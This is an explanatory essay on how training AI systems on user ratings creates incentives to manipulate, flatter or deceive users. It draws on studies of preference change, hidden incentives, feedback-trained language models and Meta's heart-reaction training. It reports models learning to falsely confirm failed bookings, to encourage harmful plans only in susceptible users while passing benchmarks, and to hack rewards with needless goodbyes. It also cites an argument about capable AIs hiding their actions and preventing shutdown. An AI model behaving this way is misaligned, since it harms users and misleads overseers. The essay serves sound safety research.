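| 2 steps | 0 | 200 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 300 |

In the middle column, a system with a horizon of one step does not influence Bob. With two steps, influencing him yields the same reward as doing nothing. With three or more, the best policy turns him into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him that way.

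If Bob judges everything at the end, the system is rewarded for influencing him even with a horizon of one, because his earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of chatbots to this case, since annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. The piano program also asks its questions after the session, so a short horizon would give it less protection than the middle column suggests.

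Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about long horizons. It concerns a person with two possible states, where one action moves her permanently from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then influence becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough, because the accumulated gains eventually outweigh the one-off loss. For example, if the system loses 50 rating points once by changing the learner and then gains half a point per session, it breaks even after 100 sessions.

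The theorem covers welcome changes, such as ear training, as well as unwelcome ones.

### Freezing the reward model

A developer might try to remove the incentive by training a reward model on the learner's ratings in January and never updating it. If the program lowers her standards in March, her more generous ratings can't increase its reward.

This removes the direct benefit of changing her, but the frozen model keeps any flaws in her January ratings, such as high scores for secretly corrected sessions.

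Freezing can also stop people from changing when they should. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose reward model is based on the initial preferences of Charlie, who approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would encourage them, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer trained the reward model, and later lost interest, the policy that maximises reward would be to draw him back to them.

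A frozen model can even reward changing someone into a person who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would make him unhappy. An assistant that maximises a reward function based on his original wishes will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and would rate every step of it at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses the old reward function.

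Developers have good reasons to update their reward models, because people's tastes change and new users arrive. But new ratings come from people the system has already influenced. If a developer asks Bob what he wants again after he has come to believe conspiracy theories, he will request more of them.

### Teaching against secret correction

Long horizons look dangerous in the conspiracy example, but they can have the opposite effect in the piano program. Suppose the learner's rating is the percentage of notes she hears as correct, divided by 15. Under plan A, the program teaches her. She plays 60% of the notes correctly in the first session and improves by 2 percentage points a session until she reaches 100%. Under plan B, the program doesn't teach her, but secretly corrects enough notes that she hears 90% as correct in every session.

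Plan B gets a rating of 6 in every session. Plan A gets 4 in the first session and 5.2 in the tenth. These are the running totals:

| Sessions so far | Plan A: teaching | Plan B: secret correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 46 | 60 |
| 21 | 112 | 126 |
| 42 | 252 | 252 |
| 60 | 372 | 360 |

From session 17 onwards, teaching her gets higher ratings per session than correcting her notes, but its total doesn't catch up until session 42. To maximise total ratings, a program should therefore correct her notes if its horizon is ten sessions and teach her if it is sixty.

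Sixty sessions is a long delay, and many systems also discount later rewards, so that each session counts for a little less than the one before. Even if the sessions continue indefinitely, plan A beats plan B only if each session counts for at least about 97.2% as much as the previous one. At 95%, the discounted totals are 112.5 for plan A (teaching) and 120 for plan B (correction).

The chance that a learner will quit has the same effect. If she has a 5% chance of quitting after each session, the expected totals are again 112.5 and 120. This assumes she is equally likely to quit under either plan, but hearing forty wrong notes in her first session might well discourage her.

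Teaching gets higher ratings in the long run here only because plan B leaves some mistakes uncorrected. If the program corrected every wrong note, she would hear 100% correct notes from the first evening, and plan A would fall 28 points behind and never catch up. The program could also teach her while correcting every note, but its ratings would be the same as if it only corrected her, so the reward would give it no incentive to teach.

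Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as another example in which a longer horizon helps. Users react well to it at first, but then lose trust in the recommendations and rate later ones lower. A system that optimises one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

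A longer horizon can reveal the delayed downsides of influence, as with clickbait. But it can also give the system time to make up for an early loss, as with Bob, or to influence the user more slowly, such as through a week of dull evenings before a rated tango. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence. For the piano program, the effect of the horizon depends on how fast the learner improves, how well the corrections work and how soon she might quit, and a developer may not know any of these in advance.

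### Is covert influence too weak to matter?

The plans also assume that secret influence works well, but there is recent evidence that it can be very weak. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

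Tadepalli (2026) makes a broader objection in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. The best models now out-persuade champion debaters and professional canvassers in studies, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of such effects outside them. If influencing people is this hard in practice, improving the product may be the easier way to get good ratings.

This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views, but it is weaker evidence about the piano program. The stealth chatbot could try to influence users only when a particular economic policy came up, while the piano program can alter every note of every session. The piano program also only has to change how she thinks one evening went, which is probably easier than changing a political opinion.

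Training can respond even to small effects. Suppose a change to the program raised ratings by only 0.034 standard deviations. By the usual statistical formula, a developer would need roughly 14,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular service could collect those in a day. The effect on any one user would be tiny, which limits the harm, but training would still reward the influence.

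Influence can also be open. The piano program can tell the learner that she has a rare gift, and she can't easily check. Warning people about the influence may not help. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by about 9 points. However, the AI relied on evidence and was much less persuasive without it, so this was mostly influence that people have reason to accept.

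Some of the influence also lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effect of praise on the learner's opinion of her own playing faded at a similar rate, praise in one session could still raise her ratings several sessions later, although the program would have to keep praising her to maintain the full effect.

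### Can training find it?

A behaviour can raise ratings without the system learning it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's results. The incentive is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the system behaves that way.

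For example, a music-teaching program has an incentive to bore the learner with a week of scales before Sunday's rating, but that incentive stays hidden if the program trains on one session at a time.

*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that a system causes in its own incoming data. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news service that tries to predict what people will click on. Its accuracy can improve because it gets better at predicting or because its users become easier to predict, which happens if their interests narrow or the unpredictable users leave.

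Krueger and colleagues tested whether a one-step horizon is enough to keep such incentives hidden, given that the benefits come later. In their simple game, a program chooses each round to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a whole point. Cooperating every time therefore earns more in the long run, but a program that counts only the current round should defect, and with ordinary training it did.

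Then they added *population-based training*, in which many copies of a program train in parallel and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each one still trained only on its current reward. Programs that cooperated had usually cooperated in the previous round too, which put them in a better position, so they scored higher and the selection process copied them. Cooperation in this game stands for any behaviour that gives up reward now for a better situation later, such as the week of scales.

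The same thing could happen in an ordinary company. Suppose a team runs twenty versions of the piano program for a month and keeps the ones with the best average ratings. Even if each version trained on single sessions, the team is selecting for results over a month, so a version that happens to lower its users' standards in the first week will do well.

Even without a population, a common method called Q-learning kept cooperating in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated the step before, and it credited that benefit to the current action.

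Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing users a type of article made them more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the service more accurate and quicker to learn, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Typically, nearly all the remaining users were of a single type after a few hundred steps.

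The extra influence appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did. This suggests that a system may have to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit its effect on people. If so, a test on an early, weak version could be falsely reassuring.

The simulation shows that changing the training procedure can reveal an existing incentive, even when the performance measure stays the same. It doesn't show how easily real readers change, because the researchers built the users' changeability into it. They tried moving the programs between separate environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation. Experiments with language models trained on user feedback test the fourth premise more directly.

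A developer may also struggle to see such a shift in the data. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that change what they predict, such as a traffic forecast that makes drivers choose another road. In the worst case, the people in the developer's data start to behave as the model predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on that data as it becomes wrong about everyone else.

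Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the size of this error. These limits become looser as a system changes more people, so there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it reliably. If the piano program has trained its learners to like its lessons, a year of their high ratings may be of little use for predicting how new learners will rate them.

### Tastes that follow the outputs

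A system can also change its users without any reward for doing so. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generative model whose outputs and users' tastes change together. In each round, the model produces several candidates and a user picks one. The developer retrains the model on the picks, and the user's taste moves towards the retrained model's average output.

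Suppose the piano program composes short pieces in two unrelated styles, tangos and waltzes. Tangos make up 0.6 of its pieces and waltzes 0.4, and the learner's reward for each style happens to be the same, 0.6 for a tango and 0.4 for a waltz. She hears two candidates at a time. Wei and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula for such a choice, with a setting for how sharply people choose. With that setting at 1, she picks a tango over a waltz with probability

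e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^0.4) ≈ 0.55.

Both candidates are tangos 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and then she has to pick a tango. There is one of each 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, and then she picks the tango 55% of the time. The new share of tangos is therefore

0.36 + 0.48 × 0.55 ≈ 0.624.

Now suppose her taste also moves halfway towards the new mixture in each round. Her reward for a tango rises from 0.6 to 0.612, and her reward for a waltz falls from 0.4 to 0.388. In the next round, she is a little more likely to choose a tango, and the model offers her more tangos.

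The first step is tiny, but the effects build up. After ten rounds, about 94% of the pieces are tangos, compared with 81% if her taste had stayed fixed. Her average reward has risen from 0.52 to about 0.85. With a fixed taste, it would have reached only 0.56, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the change in her taste. A developer looking at the ratings would probably think the composer had become much better.

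The model's starting mixture can even override what a person originally wanted. Suppose the learner slightly prefers waltzes, with a reward of 0.55 against 0.45 for tangos, but 80% of the program's pieces are tangos. In the first round, her choices reduce the tangos to about 79%. But she has heard so many of them that she now prefers tangos, so their share rises from the second round on.

Wei and colleagues call the general result "winner lock-in". When the developer trains only on the users' picks, an option with a big enough early advantage in both the outputs and people's tastes eventually takes over completely. Mixing in enough outside data prevents this.

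The researchers confirmed their results with image and text generators, but they assumed the drift in taste, citing research in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions. Their model also leaves out boredom, so it probably overstates how completely one style would win. A real learner might be tired of tangos by the tenth round, as some of Cobot's users apparently were of its roll calls.

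### Users who notice and correct faults

Perhaps users would notice that something was wrong and say so. Silver and Sutton (2025) rely on this in their plan for future AI systems, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect these systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, using *grounded rewards*, which are signals from the world such as a user's heart rate or exam results.

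People's reports can also be grounded rewards. Someone can say whether a cake was tasty, how tired she is after exercise, or how much her head hurts. Silver and Sutton argue that such reports should lead to better help than an expert's opinion of a recipe nobody has baked yet. User feedback does have this advantage, because the person who ate the cake knows how it tasted and the expert doesn't.

In their proposal, a neural network chooses and combines the grounded signals to suit the user's goal. If she wants to learn Spanish, the reward might be her exam results. Her satisfaction then adjusts the network over time, so that it can "identify and correct any misalignment". Optimisation therefore happens at two levels, with grounded signals below and user feedback on top.

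Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that rewarding very capable systems with a mixture of human feedback and lower-level signals would fail. If the reward includes human feedback, an AI can get more of it by forcing people to give positive feedback or by changing them so that they do. Lower-level signals, such as step counts and exam results, have similar weaknesses. An AI could raise a step count by attaching the fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or improve exam results by bribing the examiner. Byrnes thinks adjusting the mixture won't help, because every available mixture rewards something dangerous.

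In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver gives a partial answer using the thought experiment in which an AI covers the world in paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. Silver suggests that if the system's overall goal were human well-being, people's distress would make it change course as soon as there were too many paperclips. Silver adds that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research.

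Byrnes agrees that developers can fix many faults today by watching a system, changing the reward and retraining it. The disagreement is about what happens when a system can plan well enough to foresee the correction, hide what it is doing and prevent anyone from switching it off. Byrnes says that rewards covering only a short period might help but would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

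That argument depends on abilities the piano program lacks, such as bribing or threatening people. But Silver's answer has a problem even for a simple program. People's feedback would reveal that a system was making too many paperclips because that would upset them, whereas secret correction makes the learner happier, so her feedback hides the fault.

Using her unaided exam results as the reward would solve this at the lower level, because plan B would get no reward for its corrected notes. But suppose her satisfaction then decides which lower-level reward to use, and the system compares the two rewards over ten sessions. Rewarding exam results leads to plan A and 46 points of satisfaction, while rewarding the notes she hears leads to plan B and 60 points. The upper level would therefore replace exam results, the good measure, with the notes she hears, the bad one. It would choose correctly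 if it compared them over more than 42 sessions, but only because plan B's corrections are imperfect.

People also seem to be poor at noticing influence without help. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people seldom detected manipulative turns in a conversation, though a well-timed warning made them less likely to comply. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could undo the false beliefs their models had encouraged. In both cases, people needed information that wasn't in the conversation. The piano learner might also be willing to revise her opinion of her playing, but someone would first have to tell her that she has been pressing F.

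## When shaping the user is help and when it is distortion

A music teacher may get high ratings because she taught her pupils to hear more in the music or because she flattered them into thinking more highly of themselves. Both change the pupils who rate her. A developer who wants a system to teach its users without flattering them needs a standard for telling the two apart.

Three invented cases can test the candidates. The piano learner dislikes Bartók in January, but the program plays her some every week, and by December she loves his music. A player of a racing game thinks she is an excellent driver because the game secretly slows her opponents. A music service plays a listener with broad tastes more and more mild, pleasant songs until nothing else appeals to her, and she gives a 6 to nearly everything it plays. Most people would welcome the change in the learner and object to the other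 two.

### The same ratings, two different stories

Suppose the learner would rate two kinds of session like this:

| | In January | In December, after a year of Bartók |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar folk songs | 5 | 4 |
| Bartók | 2 | 6 |

The program should never play Bartók by her January standards, but it should play only Bartók by her December standards. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by the standards of every state the person might reach.

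The same table describes the listener if a varied mix replaces the folk songs and mild, pleasant songs replace Bartók. Any rule that picks the best policy from these numbers alone has to treat the two women alike, so it will either keep Bartók from the learner or narrow the listener's tastes.

Carroll and colleagues compare two cases that have the same states, actions and rewards. In one, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but exercise gives her energy, and then she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would approve of the trainer but object to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although the researchers acknowledge that nudging Diana could be paternalistic.

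One could reply that the numbers leave out something important, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true. Carroll and colleagues agree that a fuller description might settle the matter, but they doubt that developers could record everything relevant and get people to rate it correctly. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral judgements shift over time, reaches the related conclusion that an AI system should follow some of these shifts and ignore others, and that choosing between them requires knowing what caused them.

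### Her judgement in January, each week or in December

Suppose there are 50 weekly sessions, and the learner's taste changes after ten sessions of Bartók. The totals depend on when she judges them:

| Whose judgement counts | Bartók every week | Folk songs every week |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's in January, for the whole year | 100 | 250 |
| The learner's at each session | 260 | 250 |
| The learner's at the end, for the whole year | 300 | 250 |

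The best argument for using *initial preferences* is that the program hasn't influenced them yet. They protect the listener, who wanted variety, and the player too if she took up the game to become a better driver. But they keep the learner on folk songs forever, and they don't guarantee that a system will leave people as they are. The assistant that pushed a man into a poet's life he came to hate was serving his initial preferences, a problem Carroll and colleagues call the "writer's curse".

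Judging by *preferences at each moment* avoids that result, because the poet's misery counts while he lives through it. The person having an experience also seems the natural one to judge it. By this standard, though, the listener's year is as successful as the learner's, and secretly helping the player is fine as long as she enjoys each race.

Adding up these momentary judgements can even justify something the person never wants. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in an ordinary state gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Influencing her puts her in a more generous state, in which she gives 25 points to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. She prefers to be left alone in both states. Yet over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50 points, while influencing her at every step except the last earns 185. If the influence is flattery, a system that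 maximizes the total will flatter her even though she would always rather it didn't, because flattery makes her rate everything higher.

A user's *final preferences* have the advantage of being informed by experience. The learner knows Bartók much better in December than she did in January, and many adults are grateful to parents who made them practise. But the program has had all year to turn the user into someone who approves of it. The listener and the player are both content. For the poet, the best policy by this standard keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop. Presumably he then regains his old ambition and approves of the years he hated.

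*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes rules for humanlike AI systems, warns that someone who has gradually handed over her judgement to a system may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. It recommends looking at how she came to her decisions, including whether she had real alternatives and could disagree. By that standard, if the learner could skip Bartók in any week and kept choosing to play him, her new taste is more clearly her own than that of a listener whose service stopped offering anything else.

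### Asking both before and after

Carroll and colleagues describe a debate among philosophers about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Paul and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could itself cause people to approve of it afterwards, and suggested that they should approve of it both before and after.

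Carroll and colleagues extend this idea to whole policies. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing from every state they could reach. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but in either case, as now, would rank staying undecided last. The system may therefore encourage either career.

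This standard protects the listener, because a system can't satisfy it just by winning her over. It would also protect a player who wanted to earn her victories, but a developer would have trouble applying it, because asking her beforehand about hidden help would reveal that it might exist. The standard also forbids too much. The learner gives Bartók a 2 in January, so the program may not introduce her to his music. Diana's trainer would likewise have to let her stay on the couch.

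Asking the learner a different question might help. She may dislike Bartók and still wish she could enjoy him. Philosophers call this a *second-order desire*, a desire about what to desire. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) argues that recommender systems often frustrate such desires because they rely on behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people want to desire. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking people directly. Facebook could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and a service could later ask whether they approve of how they have changed.

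A listener who says in January that she would like to enjoy harder music, and is happy with the result in December, has approved the change both before and after it. Requiring both approvals seems the most practical standard so far, and it would rarely allow a system to narrow someone's tastes, since few listeners would ask for that. But many people who love difficult music never planned to, and a program that waited for a request would never have introduced them to it. Asking people what they want can also change their answer. In Brown's example, a frustrated lawyer realises that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law.

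### What she would endorse if she were informed

Another possible standard is what the person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. This fits most people's reactions to the three cases better than the other standards do. The player would lower her opinion of her driving if she knew about the slowed opponents. The learner would probably be pleased with her year of Bartók, while the listener might be dismayed to find out how much music she had stopped enjoying.

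Nobody can ask this informed person what she thinks. Carroll and colleagues point out that the philosopher Roderick Firth's version of such an ideal judge would have to know and perceive everything. They also cite work showing that it is impossible in general to learn people's biases, so a program can't just remove them from ordinary ratings. In practice a developer has to guess what the informed user would say, and may well guess that she would like the product.

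A more modest rule is easier to apply. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that a system should at least not worsen factual errors that affect what people want. The racing game breaks this rule if the player's false belief about her driving makes her want to enter harder races. The rule doesn't help the listener, who may have no false beliefs about her songs.

### Eight notions of alignment

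Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding what an AI system should maximise when a person's preferences can change. Some are versions of the standards above:

| Notion | How it judges a policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By her preferences at the end | Rewards producing a favourable judge |
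| Initial reward | By her preferences at the start | Can keep her from changing, or lead to the writer's curse |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have developed without the system | Gives no credit for helping her develop further, and can still lead to the writer's curse |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences at each moment, if they develop just as they would have without the system | Rules out teaching that changes her preferences |
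| Myopic reward | By the current step only | Still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences considered correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Must be unambiguously desirable, with no acceptable alternative that is better for one state and worse for none | Often leaves nothing to do |

The researchers worked out the best policy under each notion for five toy examples, including Bob, Diana and the poet. Six of the notions permit influence that the researchers consider undesirable in at least one example. The other two, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, avoid it by having the system do nothing for Bob, Diana or the poet. None of the eight notions is therefore safe to apply everywhere without further judgement. The researchers built the examples to expose such faults, so the results don't show how often real products would run into them.

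Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD is too cautious, since doing nothing always passes its test. They would allow some influence, within limits on how far and how fast preferences change. They also suggest that an educational system may be better compared with a human tutor than with no system. The piano program could then introduce Bartók if a good teacher would. They would have a system keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants, which counts against narrowing the listener's tastes. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these rules rest on value judgements. Choosing a tutor for comparison is one, since a teacher who plays only Bach would set a different limit from one who loves Bartók.

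### Influence, manipulation and deception

The three cases require a distinction between influence and preference change, terms that people often use interchangeably. *Influence* is any change that a system causes in a person's state or behaviour. A *preference change* is a change in what a person wants or likes, whether or not a system caused it. Each system influenced its user. The learner's and the listener's preferences changed as a result, but the player's may not have changed, since the game altered only what she believes about her driving.

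*Manipulation* has no agreed definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues identify four elements that a definition might use:

- **Incentive:** the system gets more reward in training if it influences the person. The racing game has an incentive to slow opponents if winners give it higher ratings.
- **Intent:** the system's behaviour makes sense as part of a reasoning or planning process aimed at some objective. This doesn't require consciousness, but it excludes a game that slows the opponents once while trying out random actions.
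- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her. If she knows and agrees, the researchers call it persuasion. If she knows and doesn't agree, they call it coercion.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

Harm is especially hard to define because it depends on what the user is compared with. If a learner is compared with who she was before she used the system, everything she learned counts as damage. Comparing her with who she would have become without the system assumes that this person would have turned out well, but some people grow more extreme in their politics even without a recommender.

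Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that this would count a system as manipulative if it orders mathematics exercises to help students learn, even though such a system must influence students to be useful.

They treat *deception*, or intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false, as a special case of manipulation. A person can also manipulate with the truth, for instance by describing real plane crashes to keep someone from boarding a flight. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) makes the similar point that chatbots that carry advertising can give accurate, balanced answers and still steer people towards a sponsor's product.

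The racing game gives the player a false belief, so it is deceptive if something in the system, or someone at the company, intends the player to have that belief. The listener's service may not have given her any false information. If it narrowed her tastes without her noticing, it is more plausible to call that manipulation than deception.

Telling the user about the system's influence would make it less covert but might not stop it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked options with the help of an AI that used personal information about them. They clearly noticed the personalisation, but their rankings still moved towards the AI's.

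Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead someone to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This condition was already in the draft that the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) sets out.

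The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. That could matter for a system that learned manipulative behaviour from ratings. But the harm requirement would probably exclude a racing game that only makes its player overestimate her driving. It might not exclude a program that does the same to people learning to drive real cars.

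### Checking skill, novelty and enjoyment

A player's sense of her own skill can be checked against her performance. If the company makes the opponents race at full speed and she drops from first place to ninth, she was wrong about her driving, whichever of her past or future selves judges it. She may only have wanted to have fun, but the result still settles how well she drives.

How new a song feels is harder to check. The music service can look up whether the listener has heard a song before and measure how much it resembles the songs she knows. These checks can reveal that the service keeps repeating songs she has forgotten, but not whether a song should have felt more or less new to her than it did, or whether she would be better off with more novelty.

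Enjoyment is even harder to judge than skill, so the choice of standard matters more. Suppose the listener used to enjoy twelve styles of music and now enjoys two. That is good evidence that her tastes have narrowed, but it doesn't prove that she is worse off. A pianist who has played only Bach for ten years has also narrowed her tastes, and few people would think she is worse off for it.

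## What happened when models were trained on user feedback

A system trained on ratings will influence its raters only if training can produce that behaviour. One group of researchers tested this by training language models on feedback from simulated users, and Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each described what their models learned from real users. Some of the learned behaviour would mislead the person giving the feedback, while some only exploited how a company collected or counted it.

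### Simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, and other language models predicted how those users would react. The researchers gave especially good conversations a thumbs up and especially bad ones a thumbs down.

They then used a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies with a thumbs up more likely and replies with a thumbs down less likely. It doesn't need two answers to the same question, so it suits the single reactions that companies get from users. The updated model held the next round of conversations, and the researchers repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations began from 128,000 different openings in four settings:

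| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy-style chat with someone tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Support for the temptation | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | Not hearing about an error | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
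| Advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Questions about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original model behaved well in nearly every case, although it gave some bad advice about first-time risks and already agreed too readily with users about politics. Training could reinforce higher-rated behaviour only if it turned up through random variation in the model's replies. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the original model.

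This happened in conversations of only one or two exchanges, so it didn't require a long horizon. In the booking setting, the user rates the conversation before arriving at the airport without a ticket. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. They attribute this to their training method and expect long-horizon manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

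### Targeting a few users

Most people who tell a chatbot they are tempted by drugs probably don't want encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some still rated encouragement higher, while the rest rated sensible advice higher. Each user had a short background, which made those who preferred encouragement sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others sound independent.

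When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while advising nearly everyone else properly. This happened even when the background didn't mention gullibility.

To see why training would favour this, suppose 20 out of 1,000 users are susceptible. Each user gives a thumbs up to 90% of the replies of the kind they like and 10% of the other kind.

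| Policy | Expected thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 116 |
| Encourage nobody | 884 |
| Encourage only the 20 susceptible users | 900 |

In this invented example, targeting earns only 16 more thumbs up than giving everyone good advice. A developer could easily miss the problem because the average rating rises by less than 2%, which looks like an ordinary small improvement.

Standard public tests, two of sycophancy and one of toxic language, didn't reveal the harmful behaviour either. Models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from it. This is probably because the test questions don't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. A separate language model could detect blatant harm in conversations like those used in training, but it often missed the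 subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

A model's written reasoning would also have been misleading. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before replying to susceptible users, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. The researchers hadn't directly rewarded these justifications, because the model's training had not included written reasoning.

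Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. They think a minority of real people might plausibly give feedback like their simulated users, but they didn't test this, because repeatedly releasing such models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. The experiment shows that even a simple training method can produce these behaviours, but not how common they would be in a real product.

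The booking result depends least on unusual users, since anyone who can't see the tool fail could believe the false confirmation. Williams and colleagues also cite some evidence from real people, a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions, even though annotators are harder to target than users.

### Heart reactions at Meta

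*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of its chatbot to get more hearts from real users. Users give a heart by holding a finger on a message and choosing the symbol, and only about 0.1% of messages get one.

The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts had a stronger relationship with whether new users were still active in their second week. (This doesn't prove that getting more hearts would keep people, since someone who likes the chatbot will probably both react warmly and come back.)

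The developers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. For ten versions of the chatbot, they compared the reward model's average prediction with the change in hearts when real users tried that version, and found a correlation of 0.95. But they hadn't trained any of those versions to get hearts, and the reward model could be much less accurate for a chatbot that had learned to raise the reward model's predictions.

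Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Training also rewarded all three for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
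| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 9.7% rise is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to almost 19%, and the calculation treats every message as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many messages.

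The goodbyes increased because people often gave a heart as they finished a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model learned this pattern, so the chatbot could raise its reward by saying goodbye, whether or not the user was leaving. In one example, a user said hello and the chatbot answered that it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest heart weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

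Goodbyes probably account for little of the 28%, though. The highest weight added them to about 2% of messages. Even if every added goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, the total would rise by only about 2%. Closing remarks without the word "bye" may also have contributed, but the most visible change was a more cheerful tone and more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone probably matters most.

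Some users may really have preferred the cheerful version. The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. The 16% drop could partly reflect that difference.

The heart predictor also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so training a chatbot on predicted hearts alone would have done little to reward accuracy.

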